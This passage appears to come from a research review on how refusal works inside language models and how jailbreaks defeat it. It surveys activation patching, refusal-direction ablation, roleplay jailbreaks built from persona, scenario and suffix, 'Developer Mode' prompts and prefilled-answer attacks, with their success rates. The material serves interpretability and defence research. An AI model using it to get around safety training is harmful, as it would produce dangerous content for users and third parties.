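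Damage could also explain this result, but here the distortion would run in the other direction. The judge counted harmful replies, and a model that writes nonsense produces few of them. Because removing many heads can make the text collapse, the researchers removed only a small number and rescaled the remaining output. Removing the same share of heads at random would show how much of the drop in harmful replies comes from the particular heads chosen. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* names self-repair as a limit on what ablation can achieve.

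The probe may partly detect harmful subject matter rather than refusal, because its training examples were refusals of harmful requests and normal answers to ordinary ones. If so, part of the drop at the end could mean that the model has stopped representing the topic and started representing the format of its answer. Harmful replies fell after the edit, which makes this less likely to be the full explanation.

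### Several directions, and training that makes them redundant

If removing a single direction stops most refusals, refusal seems to have a single point of failure, even though several directions affect it. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) describe cones of refusal directions, each containing every positively weighted combination of a few basic directions. These findings are compatible because a model can have several routes to refusal that depend on one another, so removing one direction may disable all of them.

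Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tried to train models with independent routes to refusal. They found a direction that the model needed for refusal, removed it from the model's activations, and trained the model to refuse without it. They then looked for the next direction and removed both during training, repeating this process for ten rounds and adding a direction each time. For comparison, they trained a second version in which each round removed only the latest direction.

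In Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions from the first version raised the attack success rate from 0% to 1%. In the comparison version, it rose to 97%. However, when directions were added to the first version one at a time, three of the ten each made the model refuse more than 90% of harmless requests. A direction can therefore be sufficient to cause refusal even if the model still refuses harmful requests after that direction and nine others are removed.

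The removal result is less surprising than it looks, because the last round trained the model to refuse with exactly these ten directions missing. The last five directions are also barely active on harmful requests. A harder test would be to search the finished model for an eleventh direction whose removal stops it from refusing. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds produced nonlinear mechanisms that a search for directions can't find. It is therefore unknown what produces the refusals once all ten directions are removed.

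These models also provide the failed attacks missing from Yin and colleagues' data. The rewriting attack PAIR succeeded on 18.5% of requests to Llama-3-8B before the extra training and 1.5% after it. After the training, PAIR still reduced activity along the first two refusal directions by more than half. It reduced activity along the next three by 25–45%, and the remaining activity was apparently enough for the model to refuse. Someone who recorded only the first two directions would see strong suppression during an attack that almost always fails.

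## Exchanging internal states between refused and answered requests

Activation patching replaces a component's output with one recorded in another run of the same model. Researchers can use it to run the two decisive experiments from the two-component example on real models. In that example, A was given its value from the attacked run during the plain request, and its value from the plain run during the attack.

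### How activation patching works

The experimenter needs two prompts, such as a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbroken version that it answers. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt and saves some of its internal states, for example the output of one attention head at each template token. The experimenter then runs the model on the other prompt, replaces that head's outputs with the saved ones, and lets the rest of the computation continue. The effect of the exchange is the difference between the resulting reply and the model's reply to the same prompt without the exchange.

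The experimenter can copy a component's state from the plain run into the attacked run to test whether the attack depends on the change in that component. Copying the state from the attacked run into the plain run tests whether the change is enough to get an answer.

The experimenter also chooses how much to exchange. The residual stream at one position contains everything that earlier layers have written there, so exchanging all of it near the end of the model can carry over the next token itself and reveal little about where the decision arose. Exchanging one head's output, or only the part of a state that lies along one direction, is more informative. In path patching, which is narrower still, the experimenter swaps one component's output, holds the other components at their original values, and lets the change reach only one later component or only the final token scores. This tests one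 route through the model, whereas ordinary patching measures the combined effect of all routes.

The experimenter must also choose where to insert a saved state. Two requests that differ in one word line up token by token, but a jailbreak may surround a short request with hundreds of tokens that have no counterpart in the plain version. The template tokens at the end are the same in both prompts, so the experimenter can easily exchange states there. Exchanging states anywhere else requires a rule for pairing tokens.

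### Restoring refusal with a few small changes

Kumar and Ahuja developed LOCA, a method that explains one successful jailbreak at a time. It looks for the smallest set of changes to the attacked run that makes the model refuse again. Each change takes its value from the run on the plain request, which the model refused. LOCA repeats or skips tokens of the plain request until the request is as long as the jailbreak, then pairs the tokens of the two prompts in order.

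Each change affects one token and one concept. The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks internal states down into many directions, some of which have a recognisable meaning. For token i and concept direction v, LOCA computes

d(i, v) = (∇KL · v) × ((h_plain − h_jailbreak) · v)

KL is the distance between the model's first-token probabilities for the plain request and for the jailbreak, and ∇KL is its gradient with respect to the state at token i. The first factor is how fast that distance changes as the state moves along v, and the second is how far the exchange would move the state. Their product is a first-order estimate of the exchange's effect, so LOCA can compare many candidates without running the model on each. It makes the exchange with the most negative score, runs the model, recalculates every score because one exchange can change the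 effect of the next, and chooses again. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the actual effects, and the errors were largest in the earliest layer tested.

The jailbreaks came from the collection by Kirch and colleagues. In the Llama model, LOCA restored refusal after about six changes on average. It took about nine in Gemma-3-27B, ten in Qwen3-8B and twelve in Gemma-2-2B. In Gemma-3 and Qwen3, it worked reliably only in later layers. Two earlier methods, which Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt to this task, often failed even after 20 changes. Those methods average the gradient over all tokens and choose all their changes at once, while LOCA scores each token separately and updates its scores after every change. Versions of LOCA with one or both of the earlier methods' features performed worse than the full method.

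"Refusal" here means only that the model's most probable first token is the one that began its original refusal. In 10% of the successful jailbreaks of the Llama model, the harmful reply already began with the same word as the refusal, so LOCA had almost nothing to correct. One jailbreak, for example, led a model to write a short refusal and then a second, compliant answer. The researchers also had a classifier judge full replies for 50 Llama jailbreaks, and LOCA again did better than the earlier methods. But they ran this check after all 20 changes, so it doesn't confirm that six are enough to stop a harmful reply.

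LOCA worked just as well when Kumar and Ahuja paired the request tokens at random. They suspect that most tokens of a harmful request carry similar safety-related information, so it matters little which ones are paired. But a token in the middle of a jailbreak's story has no clear value to restore, so an exchange there may insert new evidence of harm instead of undoing something the attack did. This concern applies less to the template tokens, which are paired exactly. In the Llama model, LOCA mostly chose tokens from the user's text in early layers and shifted towards template tokens in the middle layers, so its middle-layer results are better evidence about what the attack changed.

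One jailbreak told the model it was in a "Developer Mode". In layer 11, two changes restored refusal. One strengthened a concept active after harmful requests, and the other weakened a concept active after requests for code. The researchers infer that the jailbreak made the request look like harmless programming. In layer 3, LOCA needed five changes, and the last one strengthened a concept associated with harmless questions, which should have made refusal less likely. The researchers think they probably misinterpreted that concept. The exchange still restored refusal, so the causal result is more secure than the interpretation of the concepts.

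### Eight versions of a roleplay prompt

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, avoided the pairing problem by exchanging states only at the template tokens that open the model's reply. Their study is the most complete component analysis of a single type of jailbreak. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B, but exchanged individual components only in Llama.

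They wrote four roleplay prompts, such as a military briefing and a security exercise, and divided each into a persona, a scenario and a suffix with the task and output rules. Including or omitting each part gives eight combinations. For every harmful request, they also wrote a harmless one with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. The table gives the results for harmful requests, averaged over the first three models, two sets of requests and the four prompts:

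| Parts around the request | Harmful answers | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Suffix | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and suffix | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and suffix | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

Adding the scenario to a bare request raises the rate of harmful answers by 5.4 percentage points, but adding it to a request with the suffix raises the rate by 39.4 points. The effect of one part therefore depends on which others are present. The size of this interaction is less certain because the judge marked about 16% of the replies in the four-model data as uncertain. If those labels were wrong in the least favourable way, the scenario and suffix would each still increase harmful answers when the other was present, but the interaction could disappear.

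### A contrast that fades before the reply

To see what roleplay changes inside the models, Chowdhury and colleagues used the same kind of subtraction that gives the refusal direction. Let r be the mean state on plain harmful requests minus the mean state on their harmless counterparts, and let δ be the same difference with the roleplay added. The share of the original contrast that survives is

ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

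A ρ of 1 means that the contrast is as strong as before along its original direction, and a ρ of 0 means that none of it remains along that direction. For harmful requests from the AdvBench set that a model refused in plain form but not under roleplay, ρ in the last quarter of the layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request's own tokens but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens that open the reply. When the model still refused under roleplay, ρ at the opening of the reply was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30. These figures cover Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, because Qwen3 never refused under roleplay.

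The pattern fits the earlier evidence that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, but some of it was predictable. A suffix can't change the states at the request's tokens, because those tokens come before it. The states at the opening of the reply largely reflect what the model is about to write. Without roleplay, the model is about to refuse one request and answer the other. Once roleplay gets it to answer both, the two states should become more alike whatever the cause. Llama and Qwen2.5 also received a short system message with the plain requests but not with the roleplay prompts. This probably matters little, because Gemma had no system message in either case and showed the same fading.

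The researchers then tested whether these states influence the reply. In roleplay prompts without a persona, they moved the states at the opening of the reply towards the average for the same prompts without the scenario. Harmful answers fell by 13 to 72 points, depending on the model, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. Like suppression, the edit went further than the attack itself, moving the states by two to four times the average difference the scenario makes.

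### Exchanging heads and MLP outputs

Exchanging states has no strength setting. Chowdhury and colleagues tested Llama with the security-exercise prompt, without the persona. They first exchanged whole attention and MLP outputs in eight layers, then tested individual heads. They chose the components before the final test on 258 pairs of requests. The table gives the percentage-point change in harmful answers. "Removal" means that the part is in the prompt, but they replace the component's output with the one it would have without that part. "Insertion" is the reverse.

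| Part of the prompt | Exchanged output | Removal | Insertion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scenario | Three heads in layer 15 | −56.2 | +20.5 |
| Scenario | All attention in layer 15 | −37.2 | +10.9 |
| Suffix | MLP in layer 10 | −33.3 | +10.9 |
| Suffix | Three heads in layer 12 | −29.5 | +1.2 |
| Suffix | All attention in layer 12 | −23.6 | +14.7 |

In a separate set of runs with the same prompt, Llama gave harmful answers to about 72% of these requests, so exchanging the three scenario heads undoes most of the attack's effect. Surprisingly, it does more than exchanging the whole attention block that contains them. Other heads in layer 15 must respond to the scenario by favouring refusal, and exchanging the whole block removes their contribution too. Removing the contribution of one random group of three heads from that layer raised harmful answers by 16.3 points, which is direct evidence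 of this. A second random group had almost no effect, and a third, which included one of the selected heads, lowered harmful answers by 37.2 points. Because these random heads come from the same layer, they are a stricter control than the one in Yin and colleagues' study.

Removing the heads also lowered the rate of harmful answers on requests that had not been used to find the heads. The rate fell by 55.5 and 56.2 points on two later sets, compared with 81.2 points on 32 of the requests used to find the heads. The later sets were not fully independent, because 230 of the 258 final pairs had appeared in earlier analyses that could have guided the choice of layers. A language model scored the replies, and the researchers had no representative human check of its labels, but at least 145 of the 516 labels would have to be wrong for the effect to disappear.

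Exchanging the scenario heads raised refusals of harmless requests by only 0.4 points, so unlike the steering edit, it doesn't make Llama refuse everything. The results from this prompt can't show whether the exchange makes Llama less helpful with ordinary requests, because even without it, only 14.3% of the replies to harmless requests were useful, and 57.4% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. The judge also labelled 31.4% of all these replies harmful, which could reflect unsafe content or judging mistakes.

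### Why the two directions give different results

The removal result suggests that the change in the scenario heads is often necessary for the attack to work, but the insertion result suggests that it is usually not enough by itself. The two figures correspond to the indirect effect with and without the scenario, so it would be wrong to say that these heads account for 56% of the attack's effect.

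One explanation is that the heads interact with other components, so changing their output may produce an answer only if the scenario has also changed something else. Another is that the contributions add up, and the difference comes from counting only the replies that cross a threshold, as with the invented attack that lowered both A and B. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by measuring a continuous refusal score in both directions. If the heads moved the score by the same amount each way, the threshold would explain the difference. Chowdhury and colleagues report only how many replies changed.

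The asymmetry mostly reverses when the persona is present, which suggests that it depends on the prompt as much as on the component. For the suffix, removal at the layer 10 MLP lowers harmful answers by 11.2 points, while insertion raises them by 28.7. For the scenario, the figures at the layer 13 MLP are 5.4 and 26.7. A threshold would produce this pattern. With all three parts in the prompt, the attack may be well past the threshold, so undoing one component seldom brings back a refusal. With the persona and only one other part, the model may already be close to answering, so a small change is enough to make it answer.

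Insertion at the three suffix heads changed harmful answers by 1.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Insertion at a random group of heads in the same layer raised them by 11.2 points. The suffix may need the selected heads to work, but there is no sign that changing those heads alone could produce its effect.

### Failed tests for a pathway

To find out what the scenario heads respond to, Chowdhury and colleagues first tested whether they distinguish between carrying out an activity and analysing it. Llama refused every sampled request when the prompt told it to carry out the activity, but gave harmful answers to 53–81% when the prompt asked for an analysis. Moving the heads' outputs from the carry-out prompts to the analysis prompts cut harmful answers by 44 to 59 percentage points, as predicted. But moving them between two wordings of the analysis instruction also lowered the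 rate by 12.5 points in one case and raised it by 25 in another. The heads therefore respond to wording, so the experiment can't show that they represent the difference between acting and analysing.

The other test, which concerned the suffix, checked whether the layer 10 MLP works through the three heads in layer 12. If it does, holding those heads at their original outputs should weaken the effect of exchanging the MLP, but this made no difference. Holding random heads fixed weakened the effect by 6.2 points, or two of the 32 requests. Exchanging the MLP and the heads together lowered harmful answers by 53.1 points, more than exchanging the MLP alone (40.6) or the heads alone (34.4). The MLP and the heads may influence the reply by separate routes, although a test on 32 requests could miss a weak connection. The study also doesn't show whether any of these components affects refusal through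 the harm contrast that fades before the reply.

### Heads that continue a text

In the roleplay study, it is clear which run receives the internal states in each exchange. This is harder to tell in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which compared two prompts with the same words on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One prompt puts an agreeable opening for the reply at the end of the user's message, while the other puts it at the start of the model's own reply, as in a prefilled answer. Moving the opening from the message to the reply raised the attack success rate in Llama 2 from zero to between 16% and 58% on three sets of requests.

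They used path patching to look for the heads behind this difference and scored each head by

effect = KL(P_refused ‖ P_jailbreak) − KL(P_refused ‖ P_patched)

where each P is a distribution over the next token. According to their description, they put the jailbreak output of one head into the refused run. But they interpret a large positive score as a return towards refusal, and a run that already ends in refusal has nothing to return to. Under the described procedure, exchanging a head with no influence would leave P_patched equal to P_refused, so its score would be the full distance between the two runs. Deng and colleagues report only minor changes for most heads, and larger changes in both directions for a few. This fits the opposite procedure, in which the refused state goes into the jailbreak run. If that is what they did, their scores indicate which heads the attack needs, and don't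 show that changing any one of them would be enough to cause it.

The prompts also differ in whether the next token begins a new reply or continues a sentence. The two next-token distributions would differ greatly even for a harmless request, so a high score may identify heads that track position in a sentence and have little to do with safety. Running the same comparison on harmless requests would help distinguish these heads from those involved in safety.

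Deng and colleagues did follow up by zeroing the ten highest-scoring heads under the jailbreak. They called a head a "safety head" if attack success rose without it and a "continuation head" if it fell. The table gives attack success in Llama 2 after they zeroed three heads of each kind:

| Requests | No edit | Safety heads | Continuation heads | Random heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 34.0% | 11.2% | 15.6% |
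| MaliciousInstruct | 58% | 75% | 44% | 58% |

The selected heads clearly matter more than the random ones. But the researchers had used this same effect to define the two kinds of head, so the table doesn't independently confirm the labels. The attack also keeps most of its success without the continuation heads. Multiplying the output of one continuation head by five raised success on AdvBench to 53.9%, but such an increase, like suppression, may be a much larger change than the jailbreak makes. The conclusion that the attack mainly comes from a competition between continuation and safety is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. The scoring adds some doubt too, because it applied fixed rules to replies of at most 32 tokens.

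The safety heads also seem to do different things in the two models. When asked whether requests were harmful, Llama 2 correctly identified 89% of the harmful ones, but only 51.5% with its safety heads zeroed. Zeroing Qwen's safety heads left its accuracy at 97.1%, while multiplying their output by five lowered it to 44.6%. Deng and colleagues conclude that the heads recognise harm in Llama 2 and carry out refusals in Qwen, where amplifying them would push the model to answer "No". However, such a large edit could also have lowered Qwen's accuracy by disrupting the model more generally.

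### Where a harmful word takes effect

In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how refusal develops as a model reads a request. They used pairs of harmful and harmless requests that differ in a key word, such as "bomb" and "cake". They copied states from the harmful run into the harmless one, three layers at a time, and checked whether the model refused. The two runs are identical before the key word, so copying states there has no effect. Copying the state at the key word causes refusals even in early layers, as expected, since this is close to changing the word.

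Exchanging the states at the token just after the harmful word does little in early layers but is very effective in the middle ones. At later tokens, the exchange works best in deeper layers and is generally weaker. In Llama-3.2-3B, copying the states at the token after the harmful word caused refusals in more than 60% of pairs at best, compared with about 30% for the last token of the prompt. Hu and colleagues call this pattern a "refusal trajectory" and argue that methods that read only the last token miss the strongest signal. LOCA's choices shift similarly, from the user's text in early layers towards the template in later ones.

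As Hu and colleagues acknowledge, these exchanges go in one direction, so they show only which states are sufficient to cause a refusal. A state just after the harmful word may be effective because it carries information about the request's topic to later layers, even if the refusal is determined elsewhere. The first words of a reply can also mislead. Some exchanges made the model begin with "I'm", as in an apology, but it went on to say that it was happy to help, so the researchers separately marked the exchanges that produced a full refusal.

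None of the exchanges involved a jailbreak. The evidence that the trajectory persists under attack comes from a detector that reads states in the middle layers. Hu and colleagues trained it on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts and tested it on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless requests chosen to look suspicious, it detected 85–97% of prompts with an optimised suffix and at least 98% of those with a prefilled answer or an AutoDAN jailbreak. But a detector could achieve these results by recognising harmful topics, without detecting anything that causes refusal. And the suffix and the prefilled answer could not have changed the states at the request's own tokens, because both attacks add text only after the request.

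## One attack followed through its controls

A prefilled answer is a good test case because it doesn't change how the model processes the prompt, so whatever stops the refusal must happen in the reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) trace the weakness to safety training, which they find acts mainly on the first few tokens a model writes.

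### Safety training at the start of the reply

Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models. The chat and base models' next-token probabilities for harmful answers differed far more at the first few tokens than at later ones. The base models also became much safer when the researchers started the models' replies with a stock refusal phrase. The Llama 2 base model's rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Safety training can therefore achieve much of its effect just by making such openings more likely.

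The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Training can bring this product close to zero by lowering only the first factor. When h₁ is prefilled, only the second factor matters, and training may have left it almost unchanged. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 42.1% of requests with five tokens prefilled and to 57.0% with 40. Qi and colleagues then trained the model on replies that begin harmfully and turn into refusals, which lowered these rates to 2.8% and 4.5%. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow.

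*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of p, the training signal on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. Once a refusal has begun, a base model already treats the rest of it as likely, so training on those later tokens has little effect. The paper's proof assumes that p is close to 1, but in two base models of 7 and 8 billion parameters it was nearer 0.5, so later tokens should still receive some signal, though a weaker one. If the explanation is right, the weakness should also appear beyond the opening. When the researchers inserted a short harmful passage partway through a refusal, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-it gave harmful replies more than 75% of the time.

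### A harm reading that the attack cannot change

These results describe the model's outputs. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) looked for the internal cause and tested nearly every result against a control that could have overturned it. Kwon lists about a third of the results as weakened, null or withdrawn, which is unusually candid. But this is the work of one independent researcher, and the core models have only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The results below are for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct unless another model is named.

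Kwon counted refusals by matching stock phrases, a weakness that seems to matter little for the basic attack. Of 50 replies Kwon checked, 48 contained no refusal phrase, and 45 of those 48 had harmful content.

A three-word agreeable opening cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Kwon trained a probe to recognise harmful requests from the model's state at the last prompt token. Harmful requests that the attacked models answered received average harm scores of 0.91 to 0.98 across four models, about as high as refused requests. Harmless requests scored 0.04 to 0.12.

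Much of this apparent evidence that the models recognise harm and answer anyway follows from the experiment's design. The probe reads only the prompt, so the attack can't lower the score. The comparison with refused requests adds little, because they are the same kind of request without the prefill. The experiment does rule out the possibility that these models answer because they failed to detect the harm.

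With a weaker opening, the model refused 41 of 70 requests and answered the other 29, which allowed a more useful comparison. The probe ranked a refused request above an answered one 63% of the time at a layer fixed in advance, and 72% at the best layer. Chance would be 50%, and ranking requests by length or by number of alarming words did little better. The harm reading seems to have some bearing on whether the model refuses, but 70 requests are too few to say how much.

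### Putting a refusing state back

Kwon next used activation patching to test whether a harm signal in the reply would restore refusals. Replacing the whole state at the start of the reply with the average state from the end of harmful prompts restored refusal in 97–100% of cases, depending on the layer. The average state from harmless prompts did the same, so the harm information in the pasted state can't explain the result.

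Kwon calls this generic disruption. Alternatively, a state from the end of a prompt may make the model start its reply afresh, whatever the prompt was about. The model can still read the harmful request, so a fresh start would normally end in a refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gives this some support. When the researchers inserted the tokens that open a model's turn into the middle of a harmful reply, the model's harm signal was much clearer at those tokens than at the words of the reply.

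A narrower edit did better against its control. Kwon added only the harm direction, taken from the probe, to the states in the reply. This restored 48% of refusals, compared with an average of 14% for 24 random directions of the same length. On requests that Kwon had not used to find the direction, the figures were 42% and 13%. With this edit, the model refused 12% of harmless requests.

The random directions varied widely around their average, from 0% to 60%. At another layer, where the harm direction restored 33%, four of the 24 random directions restored more. The harm direction clearly does better than a typical random one, but testing only one random direction could have made the harm direction look either useless or far more specific than it is.

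### The early part of the reply

Kwon then varied where in the reply to add the harm direction. Adding it to the first half restored 42% of refusals, about as many as adding it throughout (41%). Adding it to the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength. Adding it at the first position alone restored 9%.

The edited stretch was only 22 tokens long, so its first half held the four prefilled tokens and about seven of the 18 that the model wrote. An edit to the second half therefore came after a harmful reply had begun and had little room to produce a refusal phrase. Kwon also tried editing only the tokens the model had written, which restored at most 3%, compared with 57% when the edit included the prefilled tokens. The effect thus depends on changing the states at the attacker's own words, a more specific result than the paper's title suggests.

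To restore more than one direction, Kwon subtracted the model's state under attack from its average state early in an ordinary refusal. Adding this difference to the model's state during the first half of the attacked reply restored refusal in 74% of new requests, while a random vector of the same length restored none. In Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, the difference restored refusal in 69% of requests and the random vector in 2%.

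This result passed a weaker control than the one the whole-state replacement failed, although Kwon describes them as the same control. The earlier control used a real state from harmless prompts, while this one used a random vector, which is much easier to beat. The transplanted state also comes from a model that is already writing a refusal, so it may carry the refusal's wording as well as whatever led to it. Wording alone is unlikely to explain the result, though, because the same edit raised refusals of harmless requests only from 12% to 18%. The state seems to have much effect only when the request is harmful. Transplanting it is enough to restore most refusals, but the experiment doesn't identify which components normally produce that state.

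### Cutting attention to the prefilled words

The model computes the first token of its reply directly from the last prefilled token. After that, it can use the prefilled words only through attention. Kwon therefore blocked that attention in every layer and head during the first nine steps of the reply. Adding ln(1 − λ) to a prefilled word's attention score s changes its weight before normalisation from eˢ to (1 − λ)eˢ. Setting λ = 1 removes the word, and softmax spreads its share of attention over the remaining tokens.

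The control removed the same amount of attention from tokens elsewhere in the prompt. Matching the amount matters because the prefilled words received only about 8% of the attention, while attention sinks received far more. The table gives the results for the chat model and, in the last two columns, for the base models that Kwon tested afterwards:

| Attention blocked | Chat 1.5B, refusals | Chat 1.5B, harmful content | Base 1.5B, harmful content | Base 7B, harmful content |
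| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3% | 51% | 64% | 68% |
| Early reply to prefilled words | 24% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Early reply to other tokens, same amount | 1% | 50% | 64% | 66% |
| Later reply to prefilled words | 4% | 53% | 61% | 68% |

In the chat model, blocking early attention to the prefilled words restored some refusals and removed most of the harmful content. Blocking it later, or blocking attention to other tokens, had almost no effect. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 0% to 4%. Phi-3-mini showed the same pattern, refusing 25% of the time after the early block and 1% after the control.

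These results suggest that the prefilled words suppress a safety component, which recovers once the connection is cut, but they don't establish it. A researcher who drew that conclusion might look for the heads that carry this attention and report them as the place where the attack disables refusal.

### The same cut in a model without safety training

A simpler explanation is that a language model continues whatever text it is given, and an agreeable opening is usually followed by an answer. Without access to that opening, the model can no longer continue from it, and a chat model may then default to refusing a harmful request. Both explanations predict the results for the chat model, but their predictions differ for a base model. If the prefilled words worked only by suppressing a component that safety training had created, blocking access to them should make little difference in a base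 model, which lacks that component.

In the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, blocking early attention to the prefilled words cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the matched control left it at 64%. The 7-billion-parameter base model gave nearly the same result. Since models without safety training also depend on the prefilled words, the chat model's dependence on them is not evidence that the attack disables a safety component. Kwon concludes that the attack works mainly through ordinary text continuation. The measurements by Lyu and colleagues fit this conclusion, since their base models also became more confident in each next token once a reply was under way, whether it was a refusal or a harmful answer.

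Safety training does leave some trace. Kwon measured how much of the probability that the block took away from the harmful continuation went to words that begin a refusal:

concentration = (rise in refusal probability) / (fall in probability of the harmful continuation)

For each percentage point the harmful continuation lost, refusal gained 0.24 points in the chat model and 0.03 in the base model. This eightfold difference overstates the contrast, because the harmful continuation lost 5.6 points in the chat model and 17 in the base model. Refusal's total gain was about 1.3 points in the chat model and half a point in the base model. Kwon can't tell whether the chat model's gain comes from a suppressed component recovering or from a tendency to refuse when nothing else is likely.

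The MLPs might still have contained a safety component. Kwon tested this with path patching, removing attention to the prefilled words but letting the effect reach the rest of the model only through the early MLPs. The probability of the harmful continuation fell by 21 points in the chat model and 25 in the base model, compared with 7 and 5 under matched controls. The probability of refusal barely rose in either model. This route, too, seems to handle continuation in general.

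The base model used as a control may not have been entirely without safety training. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reports that the pretraining data included text written by an earlier chat model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, and the base model could have learned some refusals from that text. The low concentration suggests that these refusals had little effect here, but testing a base model trained only on text from before chat models would show whether they did.

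The matched control also removes attention from the prompt, whereas the prefilled words come immediately before the reply. Losing the most recent words might make the model go off topic in any text. That would support Kwon's conclusion, and a direct test would be to remove attention from the opening of a recipe and see whether the model goes off topic just as often.

The block also doesn't show how the attack begins, because it can't affect the first token the model writes. By then, the prefilled words may already have changed the course of the reply. Even with the block, 76% of the chat model's replies contained no refusal phrase. A safety component could still fail at that first token without these tests detecting it.

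A model's tendency to continue a prefilled answer can also be offset by any tendency to refuse that remains later in the reply. Coalson and Hong trained five models to have several routes to refusal, and the average success rate of prefilled answers fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, although the training had not targeted this attack. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) likewise reports better resistance after training that suppressed unsafe tokens deep into the reply. Whether a prefilled answer succeeds therefore depends on safety training as well as on continuation, even if the attack doesn't disable any particular component.

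### No single head or layer

Kwon also looked for a component that refusals depend on when nobody is attacking the model. Zeroing each of the 336 attention heads in turn left refusals of harmful requests at 100%. Zeroing all the attention in a middle layer made no difference either. An edit that failed to run would give the same result, so Kwon confirmed that these edits changed the scores for the next token.

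Zeroing the first attention layer turned the model's replies into gibberish. They contained no refusal phrases, so counting those phrases alone would have made the attack look like a complete success.

The result shows that no single head was necessary for these refusals. Individual heads may still contribute, because self-repair or a wide margin above the refusal threshold could hide the effect of losing one. Kwon did not test individual MLP neurons, some of which Liu and colleagues found to shape the wording of refusals in Qwen3-4B.

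Refusal was also hard to reduce to one direction. Among the 70 requests with the weaker opening, the best single direction ranked a refused request above an answered one 73% of the time, compared with about 85% for a probe that used the whole state. Steering along a direction built from the difference between refused and answered requests restored almost no refusals under the full attack. These results may not hold for other model families, since a single direction did as well as the full probe in the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2.

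### Larger models

The attack was weaker on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which still refused 24% of harmful requests. Blocking early attention to the prefilled words reduced harmful content to zero, compared with 23% under the matched control, but did not raise the refusal rate, which was 20%. The attack therefore depended on the prefilled words in this larger chat model too, but blocking attention to them did not bring refusals back as it had in the smaller model. This fits the view that refusing is only one of the things a model may do when that attention is blocked.

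In Phi-3-medium (14 billion parameters), the attack cut refusals from 100% to 15%, and the harm score on answered requests stayed at 0.96. When attention was zeroed one layer at a time, only the first layer had a substantial effect, reducing refusals to 69%, but this test used just 16 requests. Kwon did not run the attention block on this model.

In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open-weight models and found that at least one prefilled answer worked on each. But generic agreeable openings, the kind Kwon used, succeeded on only 19.6% of requests on average across six large models, even with five tries per request. Openings that referred to the request or imitated other kinds of text did much better. Kwon's explanation is therefore best supported for small models that a few agreeable words can defeat.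 The openings that work on larger models may rely on continuation too, but they could also change how the model interprets the request as it writes, a possibility Kwon's experiments did not test.

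## Why a successful edit can point to the wrong place

When Kwon tried to restore refusals, a state copied from harmless prompts worked as well as one copied from harmful prompts. Many claims about components could fail in a similar way. A researcher edits a site, sees the behaviour change as intended, and concludes that the site is responsible. Several groups have tested this inference directly, mostly on behaviours simpler than refusal.

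### Sixteen heads for truthfulness

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) repeated a well-known experiment on truthfulness with Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model from 2023 with 1,024 attention heads. They trained a probe on each head's output to tell true answers to TruthfulQA questions from false ones, then picked the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

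The standard edit adds a fixed vector to each chosen head's output while the model writes. The vector points from the head's average output on false answers to its average on true ones. The score multiplied truthfulness by informativeness, so the model couldn't score well by giving empty answers. Wang and Veitch applied the same edit to 16 random heads and repeated this 16 times. Editing the probe-selected heads produced far higher scores (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing random heads often had no noticeable effect.

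This result is weaker evidence than it seems that truthfulness depends on those 16 heads, because the choice of heads and the edit both came from the same activations. If a head's output hardly differs between true and false answers, the method gives it a noisy vector. Editing that head may then fail because the vector is poor, even if truthfulness does depend on the head.

### The best edit for each site

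Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. They paired true answers with false ones and used a form of preference optimisation to raise the probability of the true answers. The training could change only a small addition to each layer's attention output:

x_new = x_old + (a · o) Σ_h W_h b_h

Here o is the concatenated outputs of all the heads in the layer, and W_h is the matrix through which head h writes to the residual stream. Training determines a and b_h. The vector b_h replaces the fixed vector of the standard edit, and a · o adjusts the edit's strength at each token. Setting b_h to zero for all other heads restricts the edit to the chosen ones.

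When the edit could use every head, it balanced truthfulness and informativeness almost perfectly. It worked about as well when restricted to the 16 probe-selected heads and, in many cases, when restricted to 16 random heads. The same random heads had done badly under the standard edit.

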